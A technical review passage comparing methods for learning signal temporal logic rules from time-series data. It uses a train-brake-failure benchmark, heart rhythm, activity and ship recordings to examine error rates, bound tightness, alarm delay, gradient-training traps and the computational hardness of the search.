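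Mohammadinejad and colleagues simulated 200 train runs, half with all the brakes failing. In normal runs, the train cruises at 25 m/s, its speed oscillates by 2.5 m/s either way, and it brakes when it exceeds an upper limit. They trained on 100 runs and tested on the other 100. Fronda and Abbas recreated this version with 2,000 runs, again disabling the brakes in half. Because the simulations and sample sizes differ, small differences between the errors below mean little.

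| Learner | Rule | Traces | Misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, without labels (2014) | F[0, 100)(F[10, 69)(v < 24.9) ∧ F[13.9, 44.2)(v > 17.66)) | 50 | 0 on the training traces |
| Enumerative (2019) | G[0, 100](v < 34.2579) | 200 | 0.05 in training, 0.04 in testing |
| Enumerative (2022 comparison) | G(v < 34.3) | 2,000 | 0.03 |
| FERNN (2022 comparison) | G ¬(v > 39.8) | 2,000 | 0.03 |
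| Lattice, with labels (2022 comparison) | G[1, 50.5)(v > 24.7) → G[50.5, 101)(v < 34.7) | 2,000 | shown only in a chart |
| Retrieval (2024) | a formula of at most three operators and comparisons | 200 | 0.03 on average over five test sets |

The retrieval result comes from Saveri and Bortolussi's *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data* (2024). Their program searches a database of about ten million formulas for one that separates the two classes. The database places formulas with similar robustness values close together. For the train, the search took about eight seconds. The rules it found accepted every normal run, and 93% of the runs they accepted were normal. All the errors were therefore missed brake failures, roughly six to eight in every 100.

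The enumerative method's training errors were also all missed failures, since the method allows no false alarms on its training data. An error rate of 0.05 on 100 traces means the rule missed five of the 50 failures, or 10%. A likely reason, according to Mohammadinejad and colleagues, is that the simulator sometimes started a train with failed brakes at a low speed, and the resulting trace looked normal. An upper speed limit can't detect these failures because the train never goes fast. If each of the later simulations produced a few such runs, that would explain why such different learners all have an error of 0.03 or 0.04.

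*Bridging Logic and Learning* (2025) reports a newer result on the same benchmark. It replaces the database with a transformer (the kind of neural network behind language models) that generates the formula itself. Each of the system's four versions had zero error in its best run, but two of them averaged errors of 0.043 and 0.065 over three random starts. The best rules from the four versions look quite different from one another.

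### What 5.5 m/s costs

Suppose a train with failed brakes gains 0.5 m/s every second. It takes (39.8 − 34.3) / 0.5 = 11 seconds to get from the lower limit to the higher one and travels about 410 metres in that time. Its kinetic energy, which grows with the square of the speed, rises by 35%, and whatever stops the train has to absorb the extra energy.

The delay is 5.5 seconds at an acceleration of 1 m/s². At 0.1 m/s², on a nearly flat line, it is 55 seconds, more than half the length of the recordings.

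Even the limit of 34.3 m/s catches a failure late in the original simulation, where a working train starts to brake at 28.5 m/s. A failed train accelerating at 0.5 m/s² takes another 11.6 seconds to reach 34.3 m/s. An engineer who knew the brake threshold could instead write a rule such as "whenever the speed exceeds 28.5, it falls below 28.5 again within a few seconds", and base the time allowed on the brakes' usual delays. If the rule allowed five seconds, it would raise the alarm at 31 m/s. Tightening the bound can improve a speed limit only so far, because the limit can't be lower than the highest speed reached in normal runs.

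### Why the error rate stays the same

Changing the limit from 34.3 to 39.8 m/s changes the verdict only on runs whose top speed lies between the two. Suppose four normal runs have top speeds of 28, 29, 31 and 33 m/s, and four runs with failed brakes reach 30, 42, 45 and 48 m/s. The failed run that reached only 30 m/s started at low speed. Any limit from just above 33 to 42 m/s misclassifies only that run, for an error rate of 0.125. A limit of 32 would add a false alarm, and a limit of 43 would miss a second failure. A learner therefore can't use the error rate to choose among limits between just above 33 and 42 m/s.

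In the real comparison, the two classes overlap slightly and the reported error rates are rounded. FERNN's test set had 400 traces, so a rate of 0.03 means about 12 errors, give or take two. Few trains can have had top speeds between the two limits, unless those that did were split about evenly between normal and failed.

FERNN's training may even favour a limit near the middle of the gap, which leaves both normal and anomalous traces some margin. Its training error shrinks as normal traces move further above zero robustness and anomalous traces move further below it. The enumerative method instead puts its limit at the edge of the normal runs.

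Another experiment by Fronda and Abbas supports this explanation. They replaced the labels +1 and −1 with each trace's robustness under the rule v ≤ 34.2579 and trained FERNN again. FERNN learned a limit of 34.2 m/s, with an error of 0.033. This method can't be used to find an unknown limit, because computing the labels requires knowing the limit already. But the result shows that the network can place a bound precisely when the labels contain distances. The labels +1 and −1 don't indicate where in the gap the limit belongs.

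The 11-second delay doesn't affect the misclassification rate because the recordings last long enough for a failed train to pass both limits. With shorter recordings, the delay would raise the rate. For example, a train that loses its brakes at 25 m/s and gains 0.5 m/s every second is travelling at 37.5 m/s after 25 seconds. If every failed run were like this and the recordings stopped there, the lower limit would catch all the failures and the higher limit would catch none. With equal numbers of normal and failed runs, the higher limit would then have a misclassification rate of 0.5. A developer could check for this without collecting new data by scoring each rule on the same recordings cut off at 10, 20, 30 seconds and so on.

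*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) measures the delay directly as reaction time, the time from the alarm to the hazard. For the train, if the hazard is a curve it cannot take at 45 m/s, the limit of 34.3 m/s gives a reaction time of 21.4 seconds and the limit of 39.8 m/s gives 10.4 seconds. If the driver or an automatic system needs 15 seconds to respond, only the lower limit leaves enough time.

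They also score individual readings with a tolerance window, counting an alarm as correct only if a hazard follows within a set time. This keeps a monitor from getting credit for an alarm unrelated to the later hazard. Both measures require someone to mark when the hazard began, but the train recordings have only one label for each whole run.

### Different rules with the same error

The problem affects the choice of formula as well as the numbers in it. All five of FERNN's networks, for formulas of lengths 2 to 6, had an error of 0.03 on the train. People learn temporal-logic rules partly to find out why some behaviour is normal and some is not. Fronda and Abbas conclude that if many different formulas separate the traces equally well, each is an equally good explanation, and it becomes less reasonable to regard any of them as an explanation.

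This seems right for the exact bound. Nothing in the data singles out 39.8 m/s, and an engineer would waste time looking for a physical reason behind it. But the rules describe symptoms of the same fault, failed brakes. The two plain speed limits describe the train going too fast, which the data do support, and the 2014 rule describes it never slowing down.

These symptoms occur together only if the brakes fail at the start. The table compares two trains that lose their brakes at 25 m/s. One loses them at the start, while the other oscillates normally between 22.5 and 27.5 m/s for a minute, then loses its brakes and gains 0.5 m/s every second.

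| Rule | Alarm if the brakes fail at 0 s | Alarm if the brakes fail at 60 s |
|---|---|---|
| G(v < 34.3) | 18.6 s | 78.6 s |
| G ¬(v > 39.8) | 29.6 s | 89.6 s |
| Lattice rule with labels | 50.5 s | never |
| 2014 "eventually" rule | after the recording ends | never |

The "eventually" rule accepts the late failure because the train slowed down once while its brakes still worked. The lattice rule has a similar flaw. It limits the speed in the second half of the run only if the train stayed above 24.7 m/s throughout the first half. A working train dips below 24.7 m/s almost at once, and from then on the rule permits any speed. Even when the brakes fail at the start, the rule cannot raise an alarm before 50.5 seconds, when this train would be going about 50 m/s.

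Two of the four rules in *Bridging Logic and Learning* cover only a short part of the run. One, F[18, 22] G[13, 16](x ≤ c), requires the signal to stay at or below c for three seconds at some point between 31 and 38 seconds into the recording. The other, G[16, 19] F[12, 18](x ≤ c), depends only on readings between 28 and 37 seconds. Neither could detect a failure at 60 seconds, although each made no errors on its test data. The remaining two rules set upper limits that apply from 13 or 16 seconds onwards. Their bounds, 24.64 and 1.538, cannot both be speeds in metres per second for a train that cruises at 25, so they cannot be compared with 34.3 or 39.8.

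Activity recognition provides a second case. The signal comes from a smartphone worn at the waist and measures how much the acceleration in one direction varies, on a scale that includes negative numbers. The task is to tell people who are walking or climbing stairs from people who are sitting, standing or lying down. Mohammadinejad and colleagues suggest it as a way to monitor elderly people and patients on medication. Moving is the normal class, and three learners found the same structure with different bounds:

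- the enumerative method: always x > −0.65
- the retrieval method: always x ≥ −0.75
- FERNN: always x > −0.81

None of the three rules made errors on its test data. The test sets were small, with ten traces for the enumerative method in its original experiment, but the two classes are so far apart that more traces of the same kind would probably not have revealed a difference in accuracy between the rules. Fronda and Abbas describe FERNN's bound as the tighter one because it lies closer to the traces of people at rest. For a monitor meant to detect when a patient stops moving, it is the loosest of the three, because it is furthest from the moving traces that the rule describes. If a patient shuffles slowly along a corridor and the signal dips to −0.7, the enumerative rule raises an alarm and the other two do not. None of the recordings could show which verdict is right, and that depends on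 what the nurses want to know.

When Fronda and Abbas let FERNN choose any rule length up to 6, it found another rule that made no errors. It requires that the signal either stay below −0.4 until it exceeds 1.6 or always be at least −0.8. The second condition works like the short rule. The first probably made no difference on the recordings, but it would classify a person who lies still and then jolts violently, as in a fall from bed, as active.

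A learner could show its user several rules instead of picking one without showing the alternatives. The method in *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) returns a set of formulas. With only a stopping rule, the set is large and full of near-duplicates. A limit on complexity removes long formulas, and a diversity check removes formulas whose robustness values are similar to those of formulas already in the set. For the train, an engineer who saw both the speed limit and the "eventually" rule could ask whether each would flag a run in which the brakes failed halfway through. Simulating one such run would settle the question and be more informative than another thousand traces of the original kind.

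### Making a learner prefer tight bounds

If limits of 34.3 and 39.8 m/s give the same error rate, another term in the learner's objective has to determine which one it picks. Jones and colleagues use the tightness function, which rescales each bound to between 0 and 1 within its permitted range, then penalizes high upper limits and low lower limits. It also penalizes time windows that start late, because they want rules that describe the early part of a run. The function averages these penalties and multiplies by a constant λ. If the permitted range is 0 to 50 m/s and the window starts at zero, the penalty is 0.343λ for a limit of 34.3 and 0.398λ for a limit of 39.8.

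This penalty competes with the reward for a wide gap ε between accepted and flagged traces. Raising the limit by 1 m/s adds 1 m/s to the robustness of every run. The gap can then grow by 2 m/s without any run falling further short, which lowers the objective by 2, while the tightness penalty rises by only 0.01λ. Unless λ is greater than 200, the objective is therefore lowest when the limit is at the top of its range. The penalty can work with a suitable λ, but λ has no physical meaning that an engineer could check.

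TeLEx, an earlier program that fills in the numbers of a given rule from normal traces alone, scores the margin of each trace instead. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes*, use its function, which for a robustness of r is

T(r) = 1 / (r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r)

A higher score is better, and β sets the position of the peak. With β = 20, the paper's value, the score is 0 at r = 0, rises to about 4.1 at r = 0.15, and falls back to 1.4 at r = 0.5. Maximizing the score therefore favors a small positive margin over the largest or smallest possible one.

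The best margin depends on β and on the scale of the signal. Wang and colleagues rescale every signal to between 0 and 1. If that range represents 0 to 50 m/s, a margin of 0.15 is 7.5 m/s, so the best limit for a run with a top speed of 33 m/s would be 40.5 m/s, which is looser than FERNN's. With β = 100, the best margin falls to about 0.046, or 2.3 m/s.

Zhou and colleagues report that TeLEx's function did not give tight enough bounds without manual adjustment, and that in early experiments the optimisation sometimes failed to converge. Squared error, the usual alternative, treats a run that clears the bound by 1 m/s the same as a run that breaks it by 1 m/s. Their replacement, which they average over the traces, is

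loss(r) = e^(−r) + r − 1 / (1 + e^(−2r))

They fit it to hazardous traces, to find the edge of the conditions in which an insulin command is unsafe, but the arithmetic also works for normal trains. For a run with a top speed of 33 m/s, the limit of 34.3 leaves a margin of 1.3 and the limit of 39.8 a margin of 6.8:

- loss(1.3) = 0.273 + 1.3 − 0.931 = 0.64
- loss(6.8) = 0.001 + 6.8 − 1.000 = 5.80

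The looser limit has nine times the loss of the tighter one, although the run stays within both. Breaking a limit by 1.3 m/s gives a loss of 2.30, and breaking it by 6.8 m/s gives about 890, because the first term grows exponentially when r is negative. The loss is smallest at a margin of about 0.5, which means 0.5 m/s or 0.5 km/h depending on the unit used for speed, so the choice of units affects the bound here too.

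With several runs, minimizing the loss alone can set the limit too low. For three normal runs with top speeds of 29, 31 and 33 m/s, the total loss is smallest at a limit of about 32.2 m/s, because the two slower runs outweigh the fastest one. The fastest run would then set off a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues prevent this by requiring r to be at least zero for every trace used in the fit. With that condition, the best limit is exactly 33 m/s, which the enumerative method also finds.

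All these methods depend on which runs were recorded. Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos (2015), in *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, instead search a simulation model for extreme behaviour. The engineer supplies a rule with blanks, such as c in "the speed stays below c". The program chooses starting conditions and inputs, runs the model, computes the robustness, and uses the result to choose the next run. It stops after a fixed number of tests or when the bounds stop improving. For the train, it would look for the starting speed and brake delays that make a working train go fastest.

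If the search found a normal run that reached 33.9 m/s, that would rule out every limit up to 33.9 for certain. But the search can never prove that a higher limit would cause no false alarms. For the systems in the paper, no algorithm can decide in general whether a rule holds on every possible run, so a faster normal run may always go undiscovered. The result also depends on how accurate the model is. If the real brakes respond more slowly than the simulated ones, normal trains will exceed the limit.

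A rule with two blanks, such as limits on a car's speed and its engine speed, has no single tightest version because lowering one limit may require raising the other. The program therefore maps the boundary between pairs of limits it has shown to fail and pairs it has not. An engineer can then decide which limit matters more.

### When the bound is too tight

*Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways a learner that sees only normal behaviour can fail. It can choose a rule that accepts everything, which fits all the examples but carries no information. It can also overfit by choosing the tightest possible rule, which accepts only the given examples and so rejects the next normal run if it differs from them. To avoid overfitting, Roy and colleagues limit the size of the rule and then look for one within that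 limit whose set of accepted behaviours cannot shrink any further.

A size limit stops a learner from listing the training runs one by one, but it doesn't keep the learner from setting a speed limit too low. G(v < 33) and G(v < 40) are equally short, so the tightest limit that accepts the recordings still comes from the fastest recorded run. The next normal run may be faster and cause a false alarm. If n + 1 normal runs come from the same conditions, each is equally likely to be the fastest, so the chance that the new run is faster than all n recorded ones is 1/(n + 1). With the 50 normal training runs that Mohammadinejad and colleagues used, that is about 2%. At that rate, a railway with 1,000 normal runs a day could expect about 20 false alarms daily. With 1,000 recorded normal runs, it could expect about one a day, and more if the weather, the load or the track differs from the recordings.

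Wang and colleagues measured a similar effect on simulated ships with three kinds of behaviour. They learned one rule for each kind, then tightened the bounds with TeLEx's function while keeping the rules' structures and time windows fixed. The ships' average robustness under the rule for their kind fell from 0.24 to 0.13, and the share that satisfied that rule fell from 92.4% to 87.3%. In a monitor that checked each ship against the rule for its kind, tightening would have raised the false-alarm rate from 7.6% to 12.7%.

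They had already chosen a setting that penalised such violations heavily. With a quarter of that penalty, only 75.7% of the ships satisfied the rule for their own class, but the system identified 97.6% of them correctly, compared with 96.0% at the stronger setting. Their classifier chooses the class whose rules fit a trace best, so it can be right even when the trace breaks the rule for its own class. In an experiment with a robot arm, the learned height bound for one task lay just outside the range of the recorded movements. No test movement satisfied the rule for that task, so a monitor using it would have flagged every normal movement, but the classifier still recognised 71% of them.

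An engineer can also work backwards from the time needed to respond. If the train must not reach 45 m/s, gains at most 0.5 m/s every second, and needs 15 seconds' warning, the limit can be no higher than 45 − 0.5 × 15 = 37.5 m/s. A limit of 36 m/s would meet that requirement and raise fewer false alarms than 34.3 m/s, but would give 3.4 seconds less warning. FERNN's limit of 39.8 m/s would trigger the alarm too late. This calculation needs a dangerous speed, a maximum acceleration and a response time, none of which the learners receive as input.

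## Local minima in the search for a rule

The train's looser bound delayed the alarm but left the error rate unchanged. On heart recordings, FERNN learned bounds so loose that its rules could no longer tell the two classes apart. Fronda and Abbas trained five networks, for rules of length 2 to 6, to distinguish normal heart rhythm from atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, in ten-second traces. The rule of length 2 misclassified about 10% of the test traces. The four longer rules each misclassified 47%, which is little better than tossing a coin. The length-6 rule was

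¬(F(hr ≤ 571.061) ∧ F F(hr ≥ −25.751))

where hr is the heart rate in beats per minute. No real heart rate is negative or anywhere near 571, so this rule puts every real trace in the same class. The other three long rules probably do the same. A rule with only one verdict misclassifies exactly the traces that belong to the other class, which would explain why all four errors are equal.

A longer rule can be as good as a short one, since "always always x" means the same as "always x". Each larger network also included the parts of the smaller ones, so good rules were probably available to the larger networks, but training didn't find them. Fronda and Abbas suggest that the bounds on the change in heart rate may have been too loose, or that training may have got stuck in a local minimum while looking for bounds on the heart rate itself. A local minimum is a setting that no small change improves,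 although a better one exists elsewhere.

### How a loose bound becomes a trap

Gradient descent adjusts each number in a network according to how a small change in it would alter the error. In a network built from minimums and maximums, most small changes don't affect the error. In the earlier five-sample train trace, the robustness of "always v < 34.3" depends only on the sample at 36 m/s, so the other four samples contribute nothing to the gradient.

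A very loose bound in one branch of a rule can also keep training from adjusting another branch. If one branch of an "or" has a robustness of 3 on every trace and the other never gets above 1, training never adjusts the second branch's bound. FERNN's choice blocks add to the problem because they multiply every unselected input by zero, which leaves the bounds behind those inputs unchanged.

The output layer can weaken any remaining gradient, because the tanh function that FERNN uses with yes/no labels flattens as robustness moves away from 0 in either direction. Its slope falls from 1 at a robustness of 0 to 0.42 at 1 and about 0.01 at 3.

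For example, suppose that, on FERNN's scale from 0 to 1, a normal trace stays at 0.3 throughout, a trace with atrial fibrillation stays at 0.7, and the rule is "always x < c". The error is 1 − tanh(c − 0.3) for the normal trace and 1 + tanh(c − 0.7) for the other. Raising the bound c reduces the first error and increases the second, each at a rate equal to the slope of tanh at that trace's margin.

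| Bound c | Upward pull | Downward pull | Net downward pull | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0 | 1.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.635 | 0.915 | 0.280 | 1.69 |
| 2.0 | 0.125 | 0.257 | 0.132 | 1.93 |
| 3.3 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 1.99 |

The best bound is 0.5, halfway between the traces. At 3.3 the rule accepts both, and the pull back towards the data is about 23 times weaker than at 1.0. If the recorded heart rates ran from 40 to 200 beats per minute, 3.3 on this scale would be a bound of 571 beats per minute.

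Strictly speaking, 3.3 is on a plateau rather than in a local minimum, because a faint slope still leads back. FERNN's optimiser, Adam, takes larger steps than plain gradient descent when recent gradients have been small, so with two traces this clean it would probably return eventually. But real classes overlap. If the two traces were at 0.50 and 0.52, the net pull at 3.3 would be only 0.0006, and a few unusual recordings could reverse its direction.

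A comparison in the wrong direction creates a worse trap. In the same example, the trace with atrial fibrillation satisfies the rule "always x > c" more easily than the normal one does. The total error is 2.39 at c = 0.5 and falls towards 2 as c moves away in either direction, so training pushes c outside the range of the data, towards a rule that accepts everything or rejects everything. Only reversing the comparison can fix this, but far from the data the gradient for doing that is also tiny. Fronda and Abbas do not explain how their bound reached 571, but a comparison in the wrong direction would produce similar values.

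### Was it the search or the rounding?

Rounding the weights in FERNN's choice blocks could also cause the failures by itself, if the network needed a mixture of operators to classify the traces well. Fronda and Abbas ran several variants that help separate the explanations. The table shows the errors on the heart data.

| Labels | Weights | Other change | Length 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
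| Yes/no | rounded | none | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Yes/no | rounded | early stopping | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Yes/no | rounded | no "since" | not given | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Yes/no | unrounded | none | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Graded | rounded | none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Graded | rounded | no "since" | not given | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
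| Graded | unrounded | none | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The published error rates are consistent with a test set of 58 traces. On a set of that size, rates of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10 would be two, three and six mistakes. Those differences are too small to mean much, but a rate of 0.47 would be 27 mistakes.

At lengths 4 and 5, rounding the weights raised the error with yes/no labels from 0.05 to 0.47. But an unrounded network doesn't yield a readable rule, and it can also fail. At length 3, the unrounded network had an error of 0.78, so reversing all its outputs would have reduced the error to 0.22.

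Rounding doesn't rule out accurate formulas either. With graded labels and no "since" operator, the rounded networks of lengths 5 and 6 had an error of 0.03. Changing the labels doesn't change which formulas a network can express, so the networks that scored 0.47 must also have been able to express accurate rules. The most likely explanation is that rounding makes the search harder, by cutting off the gradient to unselected branches and making the output jump whenever a block switches branches.

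Early stopping gives more evidence that the search stalled. Training ended once the error had not fallen for 50 passes through the data. If every pass takes about the same time, the reported running times imply that the length-2 network trained for roughly 3,100 passes and the longer networks for only 75 to 105, so the longer networks stopped improving after 25 to 55 passes. Extending their training to 5,000 passes left the errors at lengths 3 and 4 unchanged and lowered those at lengths 5 and 6 only from 0.50 to 0.47.

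The network that set its own rule length could have learned a short rule like the one with an error of 0.10, but it learned F(hr_diff ≤ 71.0), where hr_diff is the change in heart rate, and had an error of 0.47. This rule is as simple in structure as the successful one, so length alone doesn't explain the failure.

The graded labels were robustness values, which Fronda and Abbas computed from a short rule that the enumerative method had already found. Each label measures how far a trace is from that rule's bound. Training the network on these labels doesn't require tanh, so tanh saturation can't explain the four failures in the fifth row of the table. Graded labels are useful for diagnosis but not as a remedy, because computing them requires a good rule in advance.

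Removing "since" had no effect with yes/no labels. With graded labels, removing it reduced the error at length 5 from 0.47 to 0.03, even though the earlier formula had not used "since". The operator must therefore have affected the search. *Bridging Perception and Planning* (2025), on training robots to follow STL rules, explains why "until", the future-time version of "since", makes stable learning difficult. The robustness of "until" is a maximum of minimums that link many moments, which produces irregular gradients.

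A bracket is probably misplaced in the improved length-5 formula, which the paper prints as ¬(G¬(hr_diff ≥ −71.33) ∧ G(hr_diff ≤ 5.40)). As written, the formula would accept every real trace, because no heart rate keeps falling by more than 71 throughout a recording. That cannot give an error of 0.03. If the first "not" applies only to the first part, the formula reduces in practice to "the change never exceeds 5.40", which is close to the rule behind the labels.

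Removing "since" does not always help either. On the train data, it raised the error from 0.03 to 0.50 at lengths 4 and 6. Which networks succeed probably depends partly on chance. For the graded-label network of length 4 with "since", one table lists an error of 0.10, but the change listed in another table implies an error of about 0.46.

### Smoother operators and a different error function

One remedy replaces the exact minimum and maximum with smooth versions that let several samples influence the result. *STLCG++* (2025), which describes a toolbox for computing robustness and its gradients, gives two common forms for the maximum:

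- Softmax takes an average of the values, giving xᵢ a weight proportional to e^(βxᵢ).
- Log-sum-exp computes (1/β) log Σ e^(βxᵢ).

In both, a larger β brings the result closer to the exact maximum but concentrates the gradient on fewer samples. Developers commonly start with a small β and increase it during training.

Smoothing can make a satisfied rule appear violated. *TLINet* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for the rule "s exceeds 1 at some moment in the window", where the four margins are 0.1, −0.1, −1 and −2. The exact robustness is 0.1, so the trace satisfies the rule. With β = 1, softmax gives weights of 0.440, 0.360, 0.146 and 0.054, and the weighted average is −0.246. A learner using this score would treat a correct rule as wrong and change it.

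TLINet, their learner, rescales the margins before applying softmax. Dividing by the size of the largest margin turns them into 1, −1, −10 and −20. The weights become about 0.88, 0.12, 0 and 0, and the weighted average of the original margins is 0.076, which has the correct sign. Li and colleagues prove that the sign is always correct if h·e^(βh) > (n − 1)/(eβ), where n is the number of samples and h is an extra scaling factor, equal to 1 in the example. For 60 samples and β = 1, h must be at least about 2.3 to meet this condition. A larger h also brings the function closer to the exact maximum, so it loses some of its intended smoothness.

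For "and" and "or", TLINet gives each part of the rule a probability of being included and computes the expected result. Suppose two parts joined by "or" have robustness 3 and −1, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. The expected result is 3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.6. Both parts affect this result, so the bounds in both receive a gradient. A penalty, Σ p(1 − p), gradually pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1, where the expected result equals the exact one. FERNN instead selects one input on every pass.

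TLINet also avoids the tanh problem, because it uses a different error function. One option is e^(−yr), where y is the label and r the robustness. In the example with two traces and the bound at 3.3, this function makes the trace with atrial fibrillation pull the bound down with a strength of 13.5, while the normal trace pulls it up with 0.05. The net pull is more than a thousand times the 0.012 that tanh gives. However, one badly mislabelled trace can outweigh many correct ones.

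The other option is a hinge error, which grows in proportion to how far a trace is on the wrong side and also prevents the runaway bound. For the wrong-way rule "always x > c", a margin of 0.1 gives a total error of 0.6 for any bound between 0.2 and 0.8, and a higher error outside it. The comparison still points the wrong way, but the bound stays near the data.

On the simulated ship problem, with 2,000 traces, three TLINet networks of increasing size made no errors and trained in 27, 103 and 129 seconds. The lattice method had an error of 0.0885 after 996 seconds, and a decision tree had 0.0195 after 140 seconds. All three networks learned a rule with the same structure, in which the ship eventually gets near the port and stays away from the island during an early part of the voyage. So the larger networks did not fail here the way FERNN's did on heart data. But Li and colleagues did not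 test TLINet on those heart recordings, and its language has no "until". The user must also choose how many layers the network has and what each layer does. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* uses TLINet to learn its formulas.

Long traces make smoothing harder. Log-sum-exp exceeds the true maximum by up to (log n)/β. With 100 equal samples and β = 10, the excess is 0.46, almost half the range of a signal scaled between 0 and 1. A trace that stays 0.4 below the required level would therefore pass an "eventually" rule. Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *SparseMax-∂STL*, examine the usual correction, which subtracts the largest possible excess. With this correction, a trace that breaks the rule never passes, but the gradient spreads over more samples as the trace grows. In a simulation of a robot arm beside a person, the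 share of the gradient on the samples that broke the rule fell from 0.22 to 0.04 as the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds.

Their replacement gives samples far from the extreme a weight of exactly zero, and it kept the whole gradient on the violations at every trace length. Its error stays within a fixed limit however long the trace is. Damera and colleagues use it to plan movements under a known rule, where the structure and bounds stay fixed. Learning a rule is harder because a branch with zero weight may still contain the bound that needs to change.

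### Restarts and limits on the bounds

The simplest remedy is to train again from different random starting weights. With early stopping, FERNN's stalled heart networks ran for only 7 to 20 seconds. Twenty such runs at length 3 would take about 140 seconds, compared with 470 seconds for one full run. If one start in five led to a good rule, the chance of all twenty failing would be about 1%. However, the true success rate is unknown, and restarting would not help if every start led to the same local minimum.

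Early stopping can also end a run that would have recovered. On the activity data, the length-5 network had an error of 0.10 when it stopped early and no errors after full training. A developer can use the shorter rules as a check. If a larger network contains a smaller one but makes many more errors on the training traces, its search has failed and needs another start.

Fronda and Abbas suggest restricting the network's bounds to plausible human heart rates. In the two-trace example, keeping c between 0 and 1 keeps every margin between -1 and 1, where the slope of tanh is at least 0.42. This prevents saturation as long as the network's weights cannot magnify the margins. Fronda and Abbas had already set ranges for the enumerative and lattice methods, based on the values in the data, but not for FERNN. This difference may explain part of the enumerative method's advantage on the heart data.

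Restricting a bound's range doesn't fix a comparison that points the wrong way. The bound would move to the edge of the permitted range. The resulting rule could be as useless as one with a bound of 571, but a reviewer would be less likely to notice because a bound of 200 beats per minute looks reasonable.

### Searches that do not follow a gradient

The enumerative method doesn't use gradients, so it can't get stuck where the gradient is flat. On the heart data, it found a short rule with an error of 0.069. But it timed out at rule lengths above 2 on both the heart and road-vehicle data. This matters mainly when an anomaly requires a longer rule, because the user may wait for hours without getting one.

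Genetic search covers longer rules without trying them all. *A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data* (Nenzi, Silvetti and colleagues, 2017) removed the need for the probabilistic models that the earlier genetic learner required. Its program, ROGE, works at two levels. The outer level changes the structure of rules, mostly by swapping parts between two rules and occasionally by changing a single operator or comparison. The inner level fits the numbers in each structure. It uses the settings it has tried to estimate the score across the whole permitted range, then tests settings where the estimate is high or very uncertain. Testing the uncertain settings helps it leave a region where scores are poor.

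The score is the difference between the average robustness of normal and anomalous traces, divided by the sum of their standard deviations. If normal traces average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and anomalous traces average −1 with a standard deviation of 2, the score is 3/3 = 1. ROGE also penalises long formulas.

On the ship problem, ROGE made no errors and took 73 seconds on average. One of its rules, (y > 22.46) U[49, 287] (x ≤ 31.65), requires a ship to stay clear of the island until it gets near the port. The "until" operator (U) expresses this task in one short rule, although it makes gradient-based training difficult.

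A harder, medical test was to identify breaths in which a patient tried to inhale but the ventilator did not respond. On 288 breaths, half of them faulty, ROGE had an error of 0.17, against 0.23 for a decision tree. The genetic method also depends on its initial formulas. Nenzi and colleagues found that it could give wrong results when these were all random, so they included simple ones such as "always x < c". When they applied their previous genetic learner directly to the breaths, its error was 0.47, about the same as that of FERNN's long rules on the heart data.

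None of these methods proves that a better rule doesn't exist. In *Learning Optimal Signal Temporal Logic Decision Trees for Classification*, Liang, Cardona and colleagues (2024) turn the search into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their rule is a decision tree with a fixed maximum depth, and yes/no variables select an operator, a comparison and a time window at each branching point. The solver chooses the whole tree at once to maximise the number of traces that reach a leaf with the correct label, while an ordinary tree learner fixes its first branching point before considering the next.

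If the solver finishes, no tree of that depth, built from the same questions, classifies more training traces correctly. If it stops early, it can usually still provide a limit on how much better any other such tree could be. Either result is more informative than a low error rate for an auditor who wants to know whether the search missed something.

The method requires a lot of computation because there are so many choices. A trace with 61 samples has 61 × 62/2 = 1,891 possible time windows, and each branching point has a yes/no variable for each window. A question with two nested operators has up to 1,891², or about 3.6 million, pairs of windows. Liang and colleagues use symmetries between operators to reduce the number of constraints, but long traces still take a lot of computation. The guarantee also applies only to the recorded traces.

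### The cost of exact learning

Most theoretical results concern linear temporal logic (LTL), a simpler logic than STL in which each signal is either true or false and rules contain no numbers. Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021) note in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* that the number of LTL formulas grows about sevenfold with each unit of length. The number of one-signal STL structures, counted earlier, grows at almost the same rate.

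Even a method that avoided checking all these formulas would face a theoretical limit on its speed. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) proves that learning full LTL formulas from examples is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be true. No known method solves every case of such a problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the input.

Removing operators from the rule language makes learning fast in some cases but not in others. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) classifies the languages without "until" and negation. Learning is fast with only "always" and "and", but with only "eventually" and "and" it is NP-complete, so no fast method exists unless P = NP. One intuitive reason is that "always p and always q" merges into "always (p and q)", while "eventually p and eventually q" cannot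 merge because the two events may happen at different times. Accepting a slightly longer formula than necessary does not always remove the difficulty. For one small language, a fast method can find a formula within three times the shortest length, but no fast method can get arbitrarily close to the shortest length unless P = NP.

These worst-case results don't explain FERNN's failures on heart data, where enumeration found a rule of length 2 that worked. They matter more for faults that only a longer rule can describe.

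Raha and colleagues respond by no longer requiring the shortest formula. Their program first builds short formulas that describe events in a particular order, then combines them with "and" and "or" until they separate the classes. It improves its answer as it runs, so a user who stops it early will usually have a working formula, though perhaps a long one.

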